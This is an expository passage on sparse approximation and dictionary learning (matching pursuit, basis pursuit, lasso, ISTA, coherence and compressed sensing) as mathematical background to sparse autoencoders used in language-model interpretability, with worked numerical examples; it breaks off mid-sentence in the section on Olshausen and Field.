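# Sparse coding and sparse approximation as the background to sparse autoencoders: fixed dictionaries and input-dependent codes

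## Finding coefficients and learning a dictionary: the two problems

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the activation vector. The SAE approximates this vector with a weighted sum of a few vectors from a much longer list, called the dictionary.

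Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means tackling two older problems at once. In *sparse approximation*, the dictionary is known, and the task is to find the few weights that rebuild one input. Signal processing researchers developed algorithms for this in the 1990s, often using dictionaries of waves or wavelets specified in advance. In *dictionary learning*, the dictionary is unknown, and the task is to work it out from many inputs. Neuroscientists studying vision took up this problem in the mid-1990s. When an SAE gives disappointing results, it isn't obvious whether the dictionary or the weights are at fault.

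### The two problems as formulas

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The model behind all of this is

$$x \approx Dh = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots + h_m d_m .$$

The matrix $D$ is the dictionary. Its columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the *atoms*, normally scaled to length one. The list of coefficients $h$ is the *code* of $x$, and the *support* of the code is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients. Two numbers measure how sparse a code is. L0, written $\|h\|_0$, counts the non-zero coefficients, and L1, written $\|h\|_1$, adds up their absolute values. Codes with the same L1 can have different L0s. For example, $(3, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$ both have an L1 of 3, but their L0s are 1 and 3.

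A dictionary is *overcomplete* if it has more atoms than the space has dimensions, $m > n$. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used one with 2,048 atoms for the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The vectors $v$ for which $Dv = 0$ then form a space of at least $2048 - 512 = 1536$ dimensions. Adding any nonzero $v$ from this space to $h$ changes the code but not $Dh$. So if $x$ has one exact code, it has infinitely many, and we need a further criterion, here sparsity, to choose among them.

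For a known $D$ and a single $x$, sparse approximation is then the problem

$$\min_{h} \; \|x - Dh\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|h\|_0 \le k ,$$

where $k$ is the number of atoms one is willing to spend. This problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for every case, and practical methods approximate it. A common substitute drops the hard limit and charges a price $\lambda$ for each unit of L1:

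$$\min_{h} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dh\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1 .$$

Dictionary learning starts from many inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$ and looks for one dictionary together with a code for each input:

$$\min_{D,\, h_1, \dots, h_p} \; \sum_{i=1}^{p} \Big( \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i - Dh_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h_i\|_1 \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d_j\|_2 \le 1 \text{ for every } j .$$

The subscript on $h$ indicates that each input has its own code, while all inputs share the dictionary $D$. The limit on the length of the atoms is necessary. Without it, one could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making any code sparser.

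If $D$ is fixed, the sum splits into $p$ independent sparse approximation problems. If the codes are fixed, finding $D$ is a least-squares problem. Most classical dictionary learning algorithms alternate between these two steps, so they contain a sparse approximation algorithm as a subroutine. Sparse approximation doesn't require dictionary learning, because the dictionary can come from any source. *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling* (Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad, 2010) distinguishes dictionaries derived from a mathematical model of the data from dictionaries learned from examples.

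Dictionary learning is trivial when the number of inputs $p$ is at most the number of atoms $m$, because each input can be made an atom and then rebuilt perfectly with one coefficient. The inputs must far outnumber the atoms before the dictionary has to capture something that the inputs share.

The data don't determine a unique dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that $Dh = (DM)(M^{-1}h)$ for any invertible matrix $M$, so a different dictionary with different codes fits the same data. Most choices of $M$ turn sparse codes into dense ones, and the sparsity requirement rules these out. But a matrix that only reorders the atoms or flips their signs leaves the codes equally sparse, which is why results about recovering a dictionary are always stated "up to order and scale".

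### Two meanings of "sparse coding"

In his part of Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published in April 2024, Lewis Smith wrote that sparse coding "tries to learn an appropriate sparse dictionary from data", whereas sparse approximation looks for the best reconstruction of a given signal from a fixed dictionary. Smith complained that the structure of an SAE obscures this distinction. Its encoder and decoder are both built around a weight matrix, one mapping activations to codes and the other mapping codes back to activations, so people tend to think of them as mirror images, but Smith called them "logically separate steps".

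Not everyone uses the terms as Smith does. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, the neuroscience paper that much of the later literature goes back to, Olshausen and Field (1997) use "sparse coding" for the joint problem of finding the dictionary and the codes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "the sparse coding problem" in the same sense in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Others use the name only for finding the coefficients. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, present an algorithm that alternates between "sparse coding" and updating the atoms, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write that in sparse coding the dictionary is fixed.

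This can cause misreadings. "Sparse coding beats the SAE" might mean that somebody found a better way to learn a dictionary, or that somebody found better coefficients for an existing one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use "sparse coding" both for runs that learn the dictionary and for runs that are given the true one. Below, *sparse coding* means learning the dictionary and finding the coefficients together, and *sparse approximation* means finding the coefficients for a given dictionary.

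### What is fixed in a sparse autoencoder and what varies

Nelson and colleagues write a typical SAE as

$$h = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dh + b' .$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It multiplies the shifted activation vector by a matrix $W$ and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. ReLU sets every negative number to zero, while TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The right-hand formula is the decoder, which is the model $x \approx Dh$ with a constant vector added. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $b'$ together to reduce reconstruction error, while a penalty or the choice of $\sigma$ keeps the codes sparse.

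After training, all four are fixed, so $D$ is a fixed dictionary, like a table of wavelets, and the encoder is a fixed function. The code still varies with the input. Each $x$ gets its own $h$ with its own support, and two neighbouring tokens in one sentence may share few active atoms or none. When people talk about "the features an SAE has learned", they mean the columns of $D$, which are the same for all inputs. "The features active on this token" are the support of one $h$.

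A fixed encoder computes a code with one matrix multiplication and one pass through $\sigma$, without checking whether another code would reconstruct $x$ better. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) builds this into its definition of an SAE as *amortised* sparse inference, in which training produces one function that outputs codes for all inputs, whereas a classical method solves a new optimisation problem for each. This is faster, but the encoder's code may not be the one an exact solver would have found. Barez and colleagues say that solving for every input separately does not scale to modern language models. That seems too strong, given that Barin-Pacela and colleagues did it with 16,384 atoms on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, but the encoder certainly needs far less computation. Since the decoder is just a dictionary,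 the encoder can also be replaced. Smith instead computed the coefficients with a sparse approximation algorithm, a procedure he called inference-time optimisation.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to summarise high-dimensional data with a few directions, finds $k$ mutually orthogonal directions that capture as much of the variance in the data as possible. Unlike in sparse coding, every input uses the same $k$ directions, and each coefficient is the inner product of the input with a direction. All the reconstructions lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace, so the sum of any two lies there as well.

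Each support in a sparse model has its own subspace, so the vectors the model can rebuild exactly form a union of many $k$-dimensional subspaces. Adding two of these vectors generally gives one that needs up to $2k$ atoms. Nearly all of the difficulty is in choosing the support, because once it is known, finding the coefficients is an ordinary least-squares problem.

How many supports are there? Take a dictionary of 16,384 atoms and allow 40 of them to be active, about the L0 of one of the SAEs that Smith examined. The number of possible supports is

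$$\binom{16384}{40} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{120} .$$

PCA with 40 components has only one possible support. A sparse code has too many to try them all or to see them all in training. SAE training runs can cover billions of tokens, but fewer than one in $10^{100}$ of the possible supports can appear in that data.

### Superposition, the reason for applying the model to networks

The usual argument for treating a neural network's activations as sums of a few vectors from an overcomplete dictionary is the hypothesis of *superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out and demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that a network represents each feature of its input (say, that the text is in German) as a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. An $n$-dimensional space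 has at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a network could represent far more than $n$ features if some overlap is acceptable. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays small if only a few features are active at a time.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference in that arrangement. If two neighbouring features are both active with strength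 1, projecting the activation vector onto either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1.

If large networks do the same, then in $x \approx Dh$ the columns of $D$ would be the directions that the network itself uses, and $h$ would list the features present in one input. Elhage and colleagues described finding these directions in a trained network as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem" (in the joint sense). They also saw that nobody knows how many directions to look for, which remains a difficulty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that researchers choose the number of atoms in an SAE without knowing the true number of features.

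Whether large networks work this way is still an open question, and Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, "not an established fact". Single neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are no more features than neurons, although such neurons are often cited as evidence for superposition. Dictionary learning can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so meaningful-looking SAE atoms don't confirm the hypothesis. The two optimisation problems are well defined either way, but whether there is a true dictionary for an SAE to recover depends on the hypothesis.

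### An example with three vectors

The smallest interesting overcomplete dictionary has three atoms in a plane. Let them have length one and stand 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

This is also the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues give as the best way to fit three equally important, equally sparse features into two dimensions. Now build an input from two of the atoms:

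$$x = d_1 + 0.4\, d_2 = (0.8,\ 0.346).$$

The code that produced $x$ is $(1, 0.4, 0)$. In PCA, taking inner products would recover the code, but here the inner products of $x$ with the three atoms are $0.8$, $-0.1$ and $-0.7$. Atom $d_2$ has a coefficient of $0.4$, but its inner product with $x$ is negative because $d_1$ interferes with it.

Nor does exact reconstruction settle the matter. The three atoms add up to zero, $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, so adding the same number $t$ to all three coefficients has no effect on the sum. Every code of the form

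$$(1,\ 0.4,\ 0) + t\,(1,\ 1,\ 1)$$

reproduces $x$ exactly. Here are four of them:

| $t$ | Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $(2,\ 1.4,\ 1)$ | 3 | 4.4 |
| $0$ | $(1,\ 0.4,\ 0)$ | 2 | 1.4 |
| $-0.4$ | $(0.6,\ 0,\ -0.4)$ | 2 | 1.0 |
| $-1$ | $(0,\ -0.6,\ -1)$ | 2 | 1.6 |

Different rules for choosing among these codes give different answers. Minimising L0 leaves a three-way tie. Minimising L1 selects $(0.6, 0, -0.4)$, which drops $d_2$ and brings in $d_3$, an atom that played no part in making $x$. This ambiguity is more common in the plane, where any two of the atoms span the whole space and every input therefore has a code on each pair. Forty atoms in 512 dimensions span at most a 40-dimensional subspace, so a second exact code of the same size is much less likely. Most SAEs also forbid negative coefficients. Under that restriction, $t$ cannot go below zero in this example, and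 minimising either L0 or L1 gives $(1, 0.4, 0)$, the code that made $x$.

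## Finding coefficients when the dictionary is given, 1993 to 2006

Around 1990, most dictionaries that engineers used came from formulas. A Fourier dictionary contains sine and cosine waves that run through the whole signal. A wavelet dictionary contains shifted and stretched copies of one short wave. A Gabor function is a cosine multiplied by a bell curve, and the designer can vary its frequency, position and duration.

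The usual dictionary had $n$ atoms at right angles to one another. Each signal then has only one code, and each coefficient is the inner product of the signal with an atom. For image compression, JPEG uses cosines and its successor JPEG-2000 uses wavelets. In both, most coefficients are so small that the software can drop them. But no single family of atoms suits every signal. According to *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009), sinusoids work best for music with strong harmonics, and wavelets for images with strong edges.

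Many signals are mixtures. Suppose a recording of 1,024 samples contains a steady tone and a click that lasts one sample. A dictionary of sinusoids can represent the tone with one coefficient but needs hundreds for the click, and the reverse is true of a dictionary of single-sample spikes. Combining the two dictionaries reduces the total to two coefficients. The combined dictionary is overcomplete, with 2,048 atoms in 1,024 dimensions, so infinitely many codes represent the same recording, and choosing one requires a rule.

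Inner products no longer give the right coefficients. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (2001, first published in 1998), Chen, Donoho and Saunders distinguish *analysis*, which computes $D^\top x$, from *synthesis*, which builds $x$ as $Dh$, and warn against using the output of the first as the input of the second. The linear formula $h = D^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}x$ gives the exact code with the smallest sum of squares, but it tends to use every atom that overlaps with the signal. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a signal made of a single atom, the resulting code was spread over many atoms.

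### What the hardness result rules out

In 1995, B. K. Natarajan proved that finding the sparsest code is NP-hard. The proof turns a known hard puzzle, exact cover by 3-sets, into a sparse approximation problem. Given $n$ objects and a list of groups of three, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the groups together contain every object exactly once. Each group becomes an atom with ones at the positions of its three objects and zeros elsewhere, and $x$ is a list of $n$ ones. Each atom fills only three positions, so any exact code needs at least $n/3$ atoms. If a code uses exactly $n/3$, its atoms can't overlap, so the corresponding groups solve the puzzle. A fast algorithm that always found the sparsest code would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which would mean that P equals NP.

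All the coefficients in that solution are positive, so forbidding negative ones doesn't make the problem easy. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) adapted Natarajan's construction to extend the hardness proof to non-negative codes, the kind that most SAEs use. Settling for an error within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible, say ten times, doesn't help either. If $x$ has an exact code with $k$ atoms, the smallest error is zero and so is any multiple of it, so the algorithm would still have to find an exact code.

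These hardness results concern algorithms that must work for every dictionary and every input, so a particular problem may still be solvable. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, used branch-and-cut, a search that can discard whole families of supports without trying each one and can finish on small instances. A fast method may also succeed whenever the code is sparse enough and the atoms are different enough from each other. Such methods were already in use when Natarajan's paper came out, although nobody yet knew when they could be trusted.

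### Matching pursuit and its orthogonal version

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, chose atoms one at a time from a redundant dictionary of Gabor functions. With atoms of length one, matching pursuit works like this:

1. Set all coefficients to zero and let the residual $r$, the part of the input still unexplained, equal $x$.
2. Compute the inner product of $r$ with every atom, and pick the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
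3. Add this inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the same multiple of the atom from $r$.
4. Go back to step 2, unless $r$ is short enough or the budget of atoms is used up.

For non-negative codes, step 2 picks the largest inner product instead, and the algorithm stops when none is positive. Each step shortens the residual by a known amount,

$$\|r_{\text{new}}\|_2^2 = \|r\|_2^2 - (d_j^\top r)^2 ,$$

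so the error can only go down.

Take again the three atoms that stand 120 degrees apart in the plane, and the input $x = d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 = (0.8,\ 0.346)$. Its inner products with the atoms are $0.8$, $-0.1$ and $-0.7$. Non-negative matching pursuit proceeds as follows:

| Step | Atom and amount added | Code | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | $(0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.872 |
| 1 | $d_1$, 0.8 | $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.346 |
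| 2 | $d_2$, 0.3 | $(0.8,\ 0.3,\ 0)$ | 0.173 |
| 3 | $d_1$, 0.15 | $(0.95,\ 0.3,\ 0)$ | 0.087 |
| 4 | $d_2$, 0.075 | $(0.95,\ 0.375,\ 0)$ | 0.043 |

Atom $d_2$ looked absent at the start, when its inner product with the signal was $-0.1$. After step 1 subtracts most of $d_1$, the inner product of $d_2$ with the remainder is $+0.3$. Working in steps helps because removing a strong atom also removes its interference with weaker ones.

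From the second step on, each step of the algorithm halves the residual, so the code approaches $(1, 0.4, 0)$ but never reaches it. After each step the residual is perpendicular to the atom just used, but correcting the coefficient of $d_2$ makes that of $d_1$ wrong again, and vice versa. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, illustrated this problem with two vectors in the plane and proposed a version that fixes it. Their algorithm chooses atoms in the same way, but after each choice it recomputes the coefficients of *all* the atoms chosen so far by least squares. The residual is then perpendicular to all of them, so the algorithm never picks an atom twice and stops after at most as many steps as there are atoms. In the example it picks $d_1$, then $d_2$, and the second least-squares fit gives exactly $(1, 0.4, 0)$.

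If negative coefficients are allowed, $d_2$ and $d_3$ tie at the second step, because the residual after step 1 has inner products of $0.3$ with $d_2$ and $-0.3$ with $d_3$. The orthogonal version finishes in two steps with either atom, but choosing $d_3$ gives $(0.6, 0, -0.4)$, a different code with the same number of atoms.

The extra fitting takes computation, but it can reduce the total. With a dictionary of 351 wavelets, Pati and colleagues found that orthogonal matching pursuit needed 3 to 8 times as much computation as the plain version to reach a given error on one signal. On another signal, built from three atoms, the orthogonal version finished in three steps and the plain version needed about 20 times as much computation. Davis, Mallat and Zhang also developed an orthogonalised version in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (1994). By then, statisticians had used much the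 same procedure for decades under the name forward stepwise regression.

Finding 40 atoms in a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B's activations, takes about $40 \times 16{,}384 \times 2{,}304 \approx 1.5$ billion multiplications per activation vector, not counting the least-squares fits. That is feasible, but it is about 40 times as much computation as one pass through an SAE's encoder. Smith later replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a related sparse approximation algorithm that needs less computation.

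Both versions are greedy. At each step they choose the single best atom, and they can't remove it later. Chen and colleagues tested the plain version on a sum of two sinusoids with almost the same frequency, using a cosine dictionary with four times as many atoms as dimensions. It first chose an atom with a frequency between the two, because that atom overlapped with both. It then used its remaining steps to correct the mistake by adding and subtracting other atoms, and the result did not show that the signal consisted of two tones.

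Recomputing the coefficients doesn't fix this. In 1993, Shaobing Chen constructed a signal from ten perpendicular atoms in equal amounts, and added 1,014 decoy atoms that each contain a little of the whole signal. If the signal has length one, its inner product with each true atom is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, and with each decoy $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore picks a decoy first, and then picks every other decoy before any true atom. The 1,024 atoms are linearly independent, so the dictionary isn't even overcomplete, and the signal has only one exact code, which uses the ten true atoms. The greedy method still takes 1,024 steps to find it.

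### Basis pursuit and the lasso

Chen and colleagues proposed to stop choosing atoms one by one and to optimise the whole code at once. Counting non-zero coefficients makes for a hard problem, so *basis pursuit* minimises L1 instead:

$$\min_h \; \|h\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dh = x .$$

The three-vector example shows why minimising the L1 norm gives zeros and minimising the sum of squares does not. Every exact code has the form $(1+t,\ 0.4+t,\ t)$. Its L1 norm is $|t+1| + |t+0.4| + |t|$, the total distance from $t$ to the points $-1$, $-0.4$ and $0$. This total is smallest at the median, $t=-0.4$, where one coefficient is exactly zero and the code is $(0.6, 0, -0.4)$. The sum of squares is smallest at the mean, $t \approx -0.467$, where the code is approximately $(0.53, -0.07, -0.47)$ and no coefficient is zero.

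When the coefficients are constrained to be non-negative, basis pursuit instead returns $(1, 0.4, 0)$, the code that made the input. The constraint helps here because the true coefficients are non-negative, but it would do harm on data where atoms can have negative coefficients.

Basis pursuit is a linear program, a type of problem for which good solvers have existed since the 1940s. The program splits each coefficient into a positive and a negative part, $h = u - v$ with $u, v \ge 0$, and minimises the sum of all the entries of $u$ and $v$. The split doubles the number of unknowns. For a signal of $n = 8{,}192$ samples and a dictionary of wavelet packets, a family of about $n \log_2 n$ waveforms, Chen and colleagues had to solve a program with 212,992 unknowns. They relied on the dictionary being defined by formulas. Such dictionaries usually have a fast transform, like the fast Fourier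 transform, so the computer never has to store $D$. A dictionary learned from data generally has no such transform.

Basis pursuit separated the two close tones correctly, but it was usually slower than matching pursuit. On one signal of 1,024 samples, basis pursuit took 448 seconds on a workstation of the time, while matching pursuit took 51. Basis pursuit was a little faster on another signal, where matching pursuit ran for a long time.

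Real data contain noise, which the code should not reproduce exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore also solved a version called *basis pursuit denoising*, which allows some error and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the coefficients. Robert Tibshirani had introduced the same kind of optimisation into statistics in 1996 as the *lasso*, for choosing a few useful variables in a regression. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a dictionary of $m$ atoms, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, which is $4.4\,\sigma$ for 16,384 atoms. This is roughly the largest inner product between pure noise and any of the atoms, so noise alone rarely gives an atom a nonzero coefficient.

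### Shrinkage and iterative soft thresholding

The penalty $\lambda$ also affects the atoms that belong in the code. Take a dictionary with one atom and an input that is a single number $x$, and require $h \ge 0$. The lasso then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - h)^2 + \lambda h .$$

The derivative with respect to $h$ is $h - x + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$h = x - \lambda .$$

If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda$, then $x - \lambda$ is negative, so the best permitted value is $h = 0$. The result is therefore $h = \max(0,\ x - \lambda)$, a ReLU with its threshold at $\lambda$. Without the sign restriction, coefficients of either sign move towards zero by $\lambda$, and those with magnitude below $\lambda$ become zero. This operation is called *soft thresholding*.

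So the lasso gets the size of the coefficient wrong even when it has the right atom and no noise. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an input of 1 gives a coefficient of 0.9, because near the perfect fit, reducing $h$ slightly barely increases the squared error but lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit. The shrinkage can be larger in a dictionary with overlapping atoms. For the three-vector example with non-negative coefficients, the solution is $(1 - 2\lambda,\ 0.4 - 2\lambda,\ 0)$ as long as $\lambda$ is below $0.2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ this is $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, so the coefficient of $d_2$ is half its true value, and it reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.2$.

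When the atoms are perpendicular, the lasso splits into one such problem per atom, with the inner product $d_j^\top x$ in the role of $x$, and a single round of soft thresholding solves it exactly. For other dictionaries, several groups independently arrived at the idea of repeating the operation. Bruckstein and colleagues describe the resulting family as iterated shrinkage. Its simplest member is the *iterative soft-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA). For non-negative codes, each step is

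$$h \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\;\; h + \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (x - Dh) - \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\Big),$$

where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. The middle term moves $h$ in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, and the last term shrinks the result. Dividing by $L$ keeps the steps small enough that overlapping atoms don't overshoot together.

In the example, $L = 1.5$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a start at zero, ISTA gives $(0.467, 0, 0)$, then $(0.622, 0.022, 0)$, then $(0.681, 0.081, 0)$. Each further step closes a third of the remaining gap to $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$. The first step only multiplies $x$ by a matrix, subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU, as an SAE's encoder does, and it leaves the coefficient of $d_2$ at zero. That coefficient can become nonzero only at the second step, after the algorithm has compared its first estimate with the input.

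ISTA only multiplies by $D$ and $D^\top$ and applies a threshold, so it suits large problems, but it can be slow. After $t$ steps, the objective is provably within a constant times $1/t$ of its minimum. Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle improved this rate to $1/t^2$ in 2009 with FISTA (fast ISTA), which takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction the code just moved. To make the guaranteed error 100 times smaller, ISTA needs 100 times as many steps, while FISTA needs only 10 times as many.

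The lasso is also closely connected to the greedy methods. Orthogonal matching pursuit makes the residual perpendicular to every atom it has chosen. In the lasso solution, the residual's inner product with every active atom has absolute value $\lambda$. In the example at $\lambda = 0.1$, the residual is $(0.1, 0.173)$, and its inner product with both $d_1$ and $d_2$ is $0.1$. Bruckstein and colleagues explain that an algorithm can add atoms one at a time, much as orthogonal matching pursuit does, while keeping these inner products equal in absolute value. If it can also drop atoms, it solves the L1 problem exactly.

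### When a sparse code is unique and easy to find

Before asking whether an algorithm finds the sparsest code, it helps to know whether that code is unique. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes $h$ and $h'$ both reproduce $x$, then $D(h - h') = 0$, so the atoms with non-zero entries in $h - h'$ are linearly dependent, and their number is at least the spark. The two codes together therefore use at least that many atoms. If one uses fewer than half the spark, the other must use more than half, so the first is the unique sparsest code.

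In the three-vector example, any two atoms are independent and all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Only codes with one atom are guaranteed to be unique, and the input made from two atoms had three codes of the same size. If the atoms are drawn at random in $n$ dimensions, any $n$ of them are independent, so the spark is $n+1$ and a code with up to $n/2$ atoms is unique. For 2,304 dimensions, that would allow 1,152 active atoms. However, computing a dictionary's spark is NP-hard, and knowing that a code is unique does not provide a way to find it.

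*Coherence*, the largest absolute inner product $\mu$ between two different atoms of length one, is easy to compute and helps with both problems. If $x$ has a code with $k$ atoms and

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big),$$

then this code is the sparsest one, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit find it exactly.

The proof for the greedy method is short. Let $h_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of $x$ with $d_1$ is $h_1$ plus interference from $k-1$ other atoms, each contributing at most $\mu |h_1|$, so it is at least $|h_1|(1 - \mu(k-1))$ in size. For an atom outside the support, the inner product is all interference and is at most $|h_1|\mu k$ in size. The first bound exceeds the second exactly when the inequality above holds, so the algorithm must start with an atom from the support. The residual is again a combination of the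 same $k$ atoms, so the argument repeats.

Chen's decoys are an example of what happens outside this range. That dictionary has a coherence of 0.2, so the theorem covers only signals made of one or two atoms, and Chen's had ten.

How small can the coherence be? There is a limit, the *Welch bound*, on how well $m$ vectors can keep apart in $n$ dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}} .$$

With $n = 2{,}304$ and $m = 16{,}384$, this gives $\mu \ge 0.0193$. At that lower bound, the condition becomes $k < 26.4$. So even an ideal dictionary of this size has the guarantee only up to 26 active atoms, fewer than the roughly 40 of the SAE that Smith examined. Real dictionaries have higher coherence, so the guarantee covers fewer atoms. With random atoms, the coherence would be around 0.12, and the guarantee would cover only 4 active atoms. Coherence depends on the worst pair, so two near-duplicate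 atoms with an inner product of 0.9 reduce the guarantee for the entire dictionary to a single active atom.

Noise tightens the condition further. In the version that Bruckstein and colleagues give for orthogonal matching pursuit, noise a tenth as large as the smallest true coefficient would lower the limit from 26 to 21. The weakest active atoms thus set the limit. Activation vectors certainly contain parts that no sparse code explains, and these act as noise.

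### Why typical inputs do better

The coherence argument is based on the worst case, in which all the active atoms interfere as strongly as they can, in the same direction. This rarely happens. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions, built inputs from random supports, and ran both algorithms 100 times for each number of active atoms. The coherence was 0.424, so the theorem guaranteed recovery only for inputs made of one atom, but both algorithms found the true code for up to 26 atoms. With noise added, both still did very well up to about 15.

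The greedy algorithm usually picks the right atoms because interference mostly cancels. In 2,304 dimensions, two random atoms have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, with either sign. If 40 atoms are active with strength 1, their contributions to the input's inner product with an inactive atom add up like a random walk, to about $\sqrt{40/2304} \approx 0.13$, compared with a worst case of $40 \times 0.0193 = 0.77$ for the ideal dictionary. The input's inner product with an active atom is about 1.

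Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao developed a condition that looks at whole groups of atoms rather than pairs. A dictionary has the *restricted isometry property* for $s$ atoms with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|h\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dh\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|h\|_2^2$$

for every code $h$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. In other words, any $s$ atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If this holds for $2k$ atoms with $\delta$ below about 0.41, L1 minimisation recovers every code with $k$ atoms. The factor of two appears because the difference between two $k$-atom codes can have $2k$ non-zero entries, and $D$ must not map it to zero. Checking the property for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so nobody can simply test a trained SAE for it. For random dictionaries, though, one can prove that it holds with high probability.

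This is the basis of *compressed sensing*, which Candès, Justin Romberg, Tao and David Donoho worked out between 2004 and 2006. In compressed sensing, the sparse code is unknown, for example the wavelet coefficients of a medical image, and must be recovered from a short list of measurements, the vector $x$. Engineers can choose the measurements at random. For a code with $k$ non-zero entries out of $m$, the number of random measurements needed is at most about a moderate constant times $k \log(m/k)$. For 40 active atoms out of 16,384, $k\log(m/k)$ is about 240, roughly a tenth of the 2,304 dimensions available.

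For typical random inputs, one can even say where L1 minimisation starts to fail. As the problem grows, the change from almost certain success to almost certain failure becomes sharp, and when $m$ is much larger than $n$, it happens near

$$k \approx \frac{n}{2\log(m/n)} .$$

For this dictionary the formula gives 587. This is a rough guide because $m/n$ is only about 7, but it suggests that several hundred atoms could be active before recovery fails, compared with the 26 for which coherence guarantees recovery with an ideal dictionary.

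It is less clear whether language models are closer to the random case or to the worst case. The random results assume unrelated directions and supports drawn without any pattern. If a network gives related features similar directions, and those features tend to be active on the same token, their interference adds up instead of cancelling.

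## Learning the dictionary from data, 1996 to 2010

The idea of learning an overcomplete dictionary from examples, instead of building it from formulas, came out of research on vision.

### Olshausen and Field's account of the visual cortex

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each cell responds to a particular pattern of light and dark, its *receptive field*. The pattern occupies a small part of the visual field, has an orientation, as an edge does, and contains detail at one scale. Wavelets share these three properties. Simple cells may respond to such patterns because the patterns describe natural scenes efficiently. If so, an algorithm that searches for efficient descriptions of photographs should find similar patterns. Earlier attempts had not produced a full set of patterns with all three properties. In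 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* reported an algorithm that did.

PCA doesn't work here because, on small image patches, most of its components spread over the whole patch and don't look like any known receptive field. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which contain no information about edges. Scrambling the phases of the images while keeping the same mix of frequencies gives components that look identical.

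Olshausen and Field conjectured instead that any one natural image needs only a few elements from a large set. With $x$ for an image patch, they minimised

$$E = \|x - Dh\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j S(h_j/\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the coefficients and $S$ makes it expensive to spread activity over many of them. They tried $|u|$, $\log(1+u^2)$ and $-e^{-u^2}$ for $S(u)$, and all three gave similar results. The first is the L1 penalty of basis pursuit denoising.

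The algorithm alternates between two steps. For each patch, it holds the atoms fixed and lets the coefficients change until they settle, at the rate

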